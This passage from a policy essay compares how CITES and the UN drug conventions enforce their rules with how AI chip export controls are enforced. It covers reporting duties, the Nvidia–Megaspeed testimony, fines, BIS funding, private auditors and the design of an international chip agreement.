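Article 22 of the 1988 convention lists the INCB's options when a government neglects its duties on precursor chemicals. The INCB can ask the government for information, then call on it to remedy the situation, and must keep those communications confidential. If the government still does nothing, the INCB can report it to the other parties, the UN's Economic and Social Council and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs. Each decision needs the votes of two thirds of the full board, or 9 of its 13 members.

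Under the treaty, the Commission may then take whatever action it "deems appropriate" (United Nations, 1988). Neither provision mentions a trade penalty.

The older treaties on narcotic drugs and psychotropic substances are tougher. Two drug policy groups, IDPC and GDPO (2023), describe the treaties' enforcement articles as a four-stage escalation. At the last stage, the INCB can recommend that other countries stop trading controlled drugs with the offender. The INCB has opened proceedings against Afghanistan but doesn't appear ever to have recommended an embargo, perhaps because cutting off medicines would hurt patients first.

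### How CITES uses trade suspensions

CITES recommends trade suspensions regularly. The treaty text doesn't list them as a penalty, and a recommendation isn't binding, but members mostly follow it by refusing the country's permits. A country can face one for missing annual reports or for several other reasons:

- The Secretariat rates each country's laws on whether they name the responsible authorities, ban trade that breaks the treaty, penalise it and allow officials to confiscate the goods. More than half of members meet all four requirements. Those that don't, and keep missing deadlines to fix their laws, risk a suspension.
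- In the Review of Significant Trade, scientific committees pick out species that a country seems to be exporting too heavily. If the country can't show that the exports are sustainable, members may stop buying that species from it.
- The Standing Committee can also open a case against a country for serious failures of other kinds, as it did with Guinea over the apes.

In recent years roughly 30 countries at a time have been under at least one recommended suspension, often for a single species.

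Thailand changed its laws twice under this pressure. In April 1991 CITES recommended that members stop all trade in listed species with Thailand, which had become a smuggling hub. Thailand exports orchids, which CITES lists, so the suspension threatened growers who had nothing to do with the smuggling. Parliament passed a new wildlife law early in 1992, and CITES lifted the suspension that April.

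In 2014 CITES threatened another suspension because Thai shops could legally sell ivory from domestic elephants, which made it easy to pass off African ivory as Thai. Thailand passed an ivory law in January 2015, about two months before the CITES deadline. By mid-2016 TRAFFIC found over 95 per cent fewer ivory items on open sale in Bangkok. Some sellers had probably moved online, but the drop in open sales was too large and too well timed to be a coincidence.

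Mexico's case is less encouraging. In March 2023, CITES recommended a trade suspension because Mexico had failed to protect the vaquita, a small porpoise that drowns in illegal fishing nets. CITES lifted the suspension about two weeks later, after Mexico submitted an acceptable plan. The suspension got Mexico to produce a plan quickly, but two weeks was too short to tell whether Mexico would keep the nets out of the water.

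A suspension therefore works best when a government is being asked to do something outsiders can easily verify, such as pass a law or send a report. It has little effect on a country with no legal wildlife trade to lose.

### Why China has no reason to help

No treaty requires other governments to enforce the chip controls, and selling smuggled chips isn't an offence in China, so the Chinese police have no grounds to open a case. Chinese law can even work against the controls, because a 2021 law lets Chinese organisations sue anyone who helps carry out foreign restrictions that Beijing considers discriminatory.

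One objection is that governments often don't want to help with precursors or wildlife either. China suspended counter-narcotics cooperation with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed it only after a summit in November 2023. In November 2025, China introduced a licence requirement for 13 fentanyl precursors as part of a trade deal in which the United States halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China had been a party to the 1988 convention throughout, so membership alone didn't secure its cooperation.

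The objection is right about motives, but domestic law also matters because it lets officials act once their government is willing. Guinean police could arrest the former head of the CITES office because selling permits was a crime in Guinea. Chinese police could return to precursor cases under existing laws when relations with Washington improved. Chinese customs officers held more than a million Nigerian logs for lack of CITES papers, but they have no duty to check a server for an American licence. Under the precursor and wildlife controls, an unwilling government is usually neglecting its own rules, and a new minister or a better trade offer can change that, whereas for chips Beijing would first have to adopt a rule it opposes.

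### Pressure on transit countries

BIS has much more influence over countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, because they want American chips for their own data centres. Malaysia announced its permit rule for AI chips on 14 July 2025, ten days after Bloomberg reported that the US government was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The timing suggests that the threat of restrictions helped prompt the rule, although Malaysia may already have been preparing it.

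The November 2026 rule explicitly threatens countries that "tolerate evasion". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department says it will watch for such countries and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules. It can also blacklist individual companies. Singapore first responded that it was studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

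These measures resemble a CITES suspension, but a country threatened with suspension under CITES usually gets a list of things to fix and a deadline. The rule's summary doesn't define tolerating evasion or explain how one of the five countries could get its licence requirement removed. A government that doesn't know how to get the requirement removed has less reason to pay for more customs inspectors. BIS could publish conditions, such as permits for re-exports and access for American inspectors, and drop the requirement for countries that meet them.

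CSIS recommends posting more American enforcement staff with foreign governments and sharing data with customs agencies in places such as Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong. Hong Kong is an unlikely partner, because its government says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions.

### What must a seller report?

Under the 1988 convention, chemical companies must report suspicious orders, which the INCB defines as those of a "questionable, dishonest or unusual character" that give reason to believe the chemical is destined for illicit drug manufacture. American law is more specific. A company must tell the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) about an extraordinary quantity, an unusual method of payment or delivery, or anything else it thinks may point to illegal use. It must also report unusual losses.

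| Question | US law on the most tightly controlled chemicals | US law on AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a distributor need a registration? | Yes, from the DEA | No |
| Must it report suspicious orders? | Yes | No general duty |
| Must it report unexplained losses? | Yes | No general duty |
| Can it lose the right to trade? | Yes, if the DEA revokes its registration | Yes, if BIS issues a denial order |
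| When is it liable for a customer's diversion? | If it knew or had reasonable cause to believe | If it had "knowledge", which includes ignoring a high probability |

A chip seller that is suspicious of a buyer has to ask questions and refuse the sale if the answers don't resolve its suspicions. It generally doesn't have to tell BIS, so the buyer can try another seller. Under a rule like the one for precursor chemicals, Super Micro's compliance staff would have had to report the orders they held, and BIS could have asked the company's competitors whether the same buyer had approached them. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, but an odd order may not meet that standard.

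A reporting duty doesn't help if companies ignore it. McKesson, an American drug wholesaler, had to report suspicious orders of controlled medicines such as opioid painkillers. According to the Justice Department, it processed more than 1.6 million orders in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious. It had already paid $13 million in 2008 to settle similar allegations. In 2017 it paid $150 million and agreed to stop shipping controlled medicines from four of its distribution centres, in some cases for years.

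Too many reports can also be a problem. American banks, which risk heavy fines if they miss a suspicious transaction, file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. Large chip orders are much rarer than bank transfers. If BIS limited the reporting duty to orders above, say, 100 chips, its staff could probably read every report.

### The "knowledge" standard

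Nvidia or a server maker is liable for a reseller's diversion if it has "knowledge" of it. Under US export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that diversion is highly probable, which officials can infer when a company disregards facts or avoids learning them.

The standard doesn't protect a company that exports without a required licence, since BIS can impose a civil penalty whatever the company knew. The November rule therefore exposes more sellers to penalties regardless of what they knew. Before the rule, a company selling to a Malaysian cloud provider was at fault mainly if it knew or should have known of a diversion plan. It now needs a licence for the sale itself, unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent.

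That exemption assumes American companies are safer buyers, which isn't always true. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company, who is accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers.

For remote access, the rule still depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster. If a data centre later takes on enough Chinese customers to cross the limit, the data centre needs the licence. Linked data centres count together towards the limit, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by splitting a cluster among connected sites. Unconnected sites still seem to count separately.

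### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia's defence relies heavily on what it believed. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. He also said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

Under questioning at a hearing, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that diversion happened further down the supply chain, after the company had sold its chips to computer makers. Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers linked to China's military. Huang replied that the end users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

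In *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, Geraghty (2026) objects that the law requires companies to ask questions, verify the answers and turn down suspicious sales. Huang and Geraghty could both be right, because Nvidia may have sincerely trusted its customer and still asked too little. Huang's statement describes a team that looks for red flags, but not what that team asked Megaspeed or what Megaspeed answered.

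A duty to report orders based on their size would avoid much of this argument. Under a rule modelled on the chemical law, Megaspeed's purchases would have counted as an extraordinary quantity for a company with no revenue in 2023, whether or not anyone at Nvidia distrusted it. Sales to many honest new cloud companies would also have to be reported, but officials would only review them, and the report wouldn't block the sale.

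Huang also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, which he had not volunteered to Nvidia's board. He said he never gave her confidential information and had no reason to think she was a Chinese intelligence asset. A compliance team can't account for its chief executive's conflict of interest if nobody tells it. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on export controls. Their value will depend on whether they can stop a sale the chief executive wants, which Huang's statement doesn't address.

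At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren also raised the government's own efforts, asking why officials had let Huang put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). When she asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, he answered, "Not that I recall" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*). He was apparently leaving out the House members who had questioned him for more than 11 hours two days earlier.

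The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). A department official told Newsweek that it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang. That is less reassuring if Huang is right in recalling that investigators had not interviewed him about smuggling in the 18 months since Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

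### Fines and lost access

BIS can fine a company about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. People who break the rules wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years. Some of the largest recent penalties concern products other than AI chips:

- Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei.
- Cadence, which makes chip design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.
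- Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the chipmaking equipment it had sent to China's largest chipmaker.

Even the maximum fine may not deter a smuggler. Chips bought for $1 million can sell in China for $1.5 million to $2 million, a gain of $500,000 to $1 million before costs. The maximum fine is $2 million, so the chance of having to pay it must be at least:

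$0.5 million ÷ $2 million = 25%

$1 million ÷ $2 million = 50%

At Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 per cent, fines would cancel the smaller gain but only half of the larger one, even if BIS imposed the maximum on every smuggler it discovered and collected all the money. A shell company usually won't pay at all. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people whom American or allied police can reach, and one of the three defendants in the Super Micro case is still at large.

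Fines are also small for the largest sellers. At last quarter's rate, Nvidia's data centre business takes in $300 million about every six hours.

Losing access to American goods can do far more than a fine to make a company comply. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, agreed in 2017 to pay $892 million for illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. BIS then found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved. In April 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying it, and within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations. To get the ban lifted, it paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American-chosen compliance monitors for ten years.

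Politics can also limit such a penalty, as when President Trump intervened to help ZTE after China's president, Xi Jinping, appealed to him. BIS would find it even harder to ban Nvidia from exporting, because the ban would hurt the American industry that the controls are meant to protect. A narrower penalty would be a more credible threat. BIS could bar one distributor, or require a licence for everything a careless seller ships to a particular country, much as McKesson's penalty covered only some of its distribution centres.

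Whistleblowers could raise the chance of detection. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in April 2025, would pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their tips. For a fine the size of Seagate's, the reward would be at least $30 million, enough to persuade a warehouse manager who has seen dummy servers to report them.

### Who pays for enforcement?

Before the November 2024 election, BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million for all the technologies it controls, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the Trump administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full $450 million would not be enough, partly because BIS's technology is also outdated.

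The CITES Secretariat can operate on roughly $7 million a year in core funding because its members' customs officers carry out the inspections. BIS has to pay for much of its own checking abroad.

The money is small compared with the trade. At Nvidia's current rate of sales, a fee of 0.1 per cent on data centre products would raise about $430 million a year, nearly the whole budget request. The fee on a server with $240,000 worth of chips would be $240. Congress would probably have to authorise the fee, and BIS would need time to hire and train people before the money did much good.

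### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors to inspect data centres and check whether sellers properly screened their customers. No such accreditation exists yet. Auditors could expand faster than a government agency, but they would need access to confidential export filings, which BIS could provide through a secure platform.

The main danger is that a company paying for an audit wants a clean result and can hire a different auditor next year if it doesn't get one. The "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro allegations is an extreme example.

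In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy on a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

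A chip audit could copy each of those features, with BIS choosing the auditor, paying from a fund that all sellers contribute to and sending its own officers to recheck a sample of sites. The Gujarat factories had no foreign government helping them hide their emissions, so the result may not fully apply to large smuggling networks. It is still good evidence against letting chip buyers choose their own auditors.

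### What would an agreement on chips need?

An international agreement could take two forms. The United States could agree on controls with countries that make or trade chips, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Malaysia and Singapore. China would stay outside the agreement and still have reasons to buy smuggled chips. Alternatively, the United States and China could both accept limits on large AI systems for the sake of safety, and count chips to check for cheating. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that methods developed for export controls could later help monitor such an agreement.

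The first kind has a precedent in CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. It had no treaty and no penalties of its own. After the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, Japan tightened its export law under heavy American pressure.

The most useful thing for an AI chip agreement to copy from CITES and the 1988 UN drug convention is the duty to make violations a crime under domestic law. CITES requires its members to penalise illegal trade and allow for confiscation, and the 1988 convention requires its parties to punish people who knowingly supply drug makers. With a similar clause, Malaysian prosecutors could charge someone with smuggling chips without first having to find a false statement. If the agreement included China, Chinese prosecutors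 could do the same in Shenzhen.

Members would also need a penalty they were willing to use. The INCB's power to publicise a failure is probably too weak, since a government that wanted more computing power could tolerate the embarrassment. A trade suspension like those under CITES would be much stronger against a country that depends on imported chips. It would be weaker against China, which makes some of its own, and nobody could realistically suspend supplies to the United States, whose companies design most of them. An agreement between China and the United States would have to rely on each side's threat to stop complying if the other cheated.

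That threat only works if each side can detect cheating in time. Guinea put off the CITES Secretariat's visit until the Standing Committee took up the matter, and a data centre could be emptied in far less time. Members of a chip agreement would therefore have to agree to short-notice inspections when they joined. CITES also calls for comparable documents when its members trade with countries outside the treaty, and a chip agreement would need the same rule to stop smugglers from routing shipments through non-members.

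An agreement on tracking AI chips would be better without some CITES terms, such as the right to enter a reservation on a newly listed species. A member that does so doesn't have to apply the treaty's trade rules to that species. If a country with large data centres could opt out of controls on the newest generation of chips, smugglers would have an obvious place to send them.
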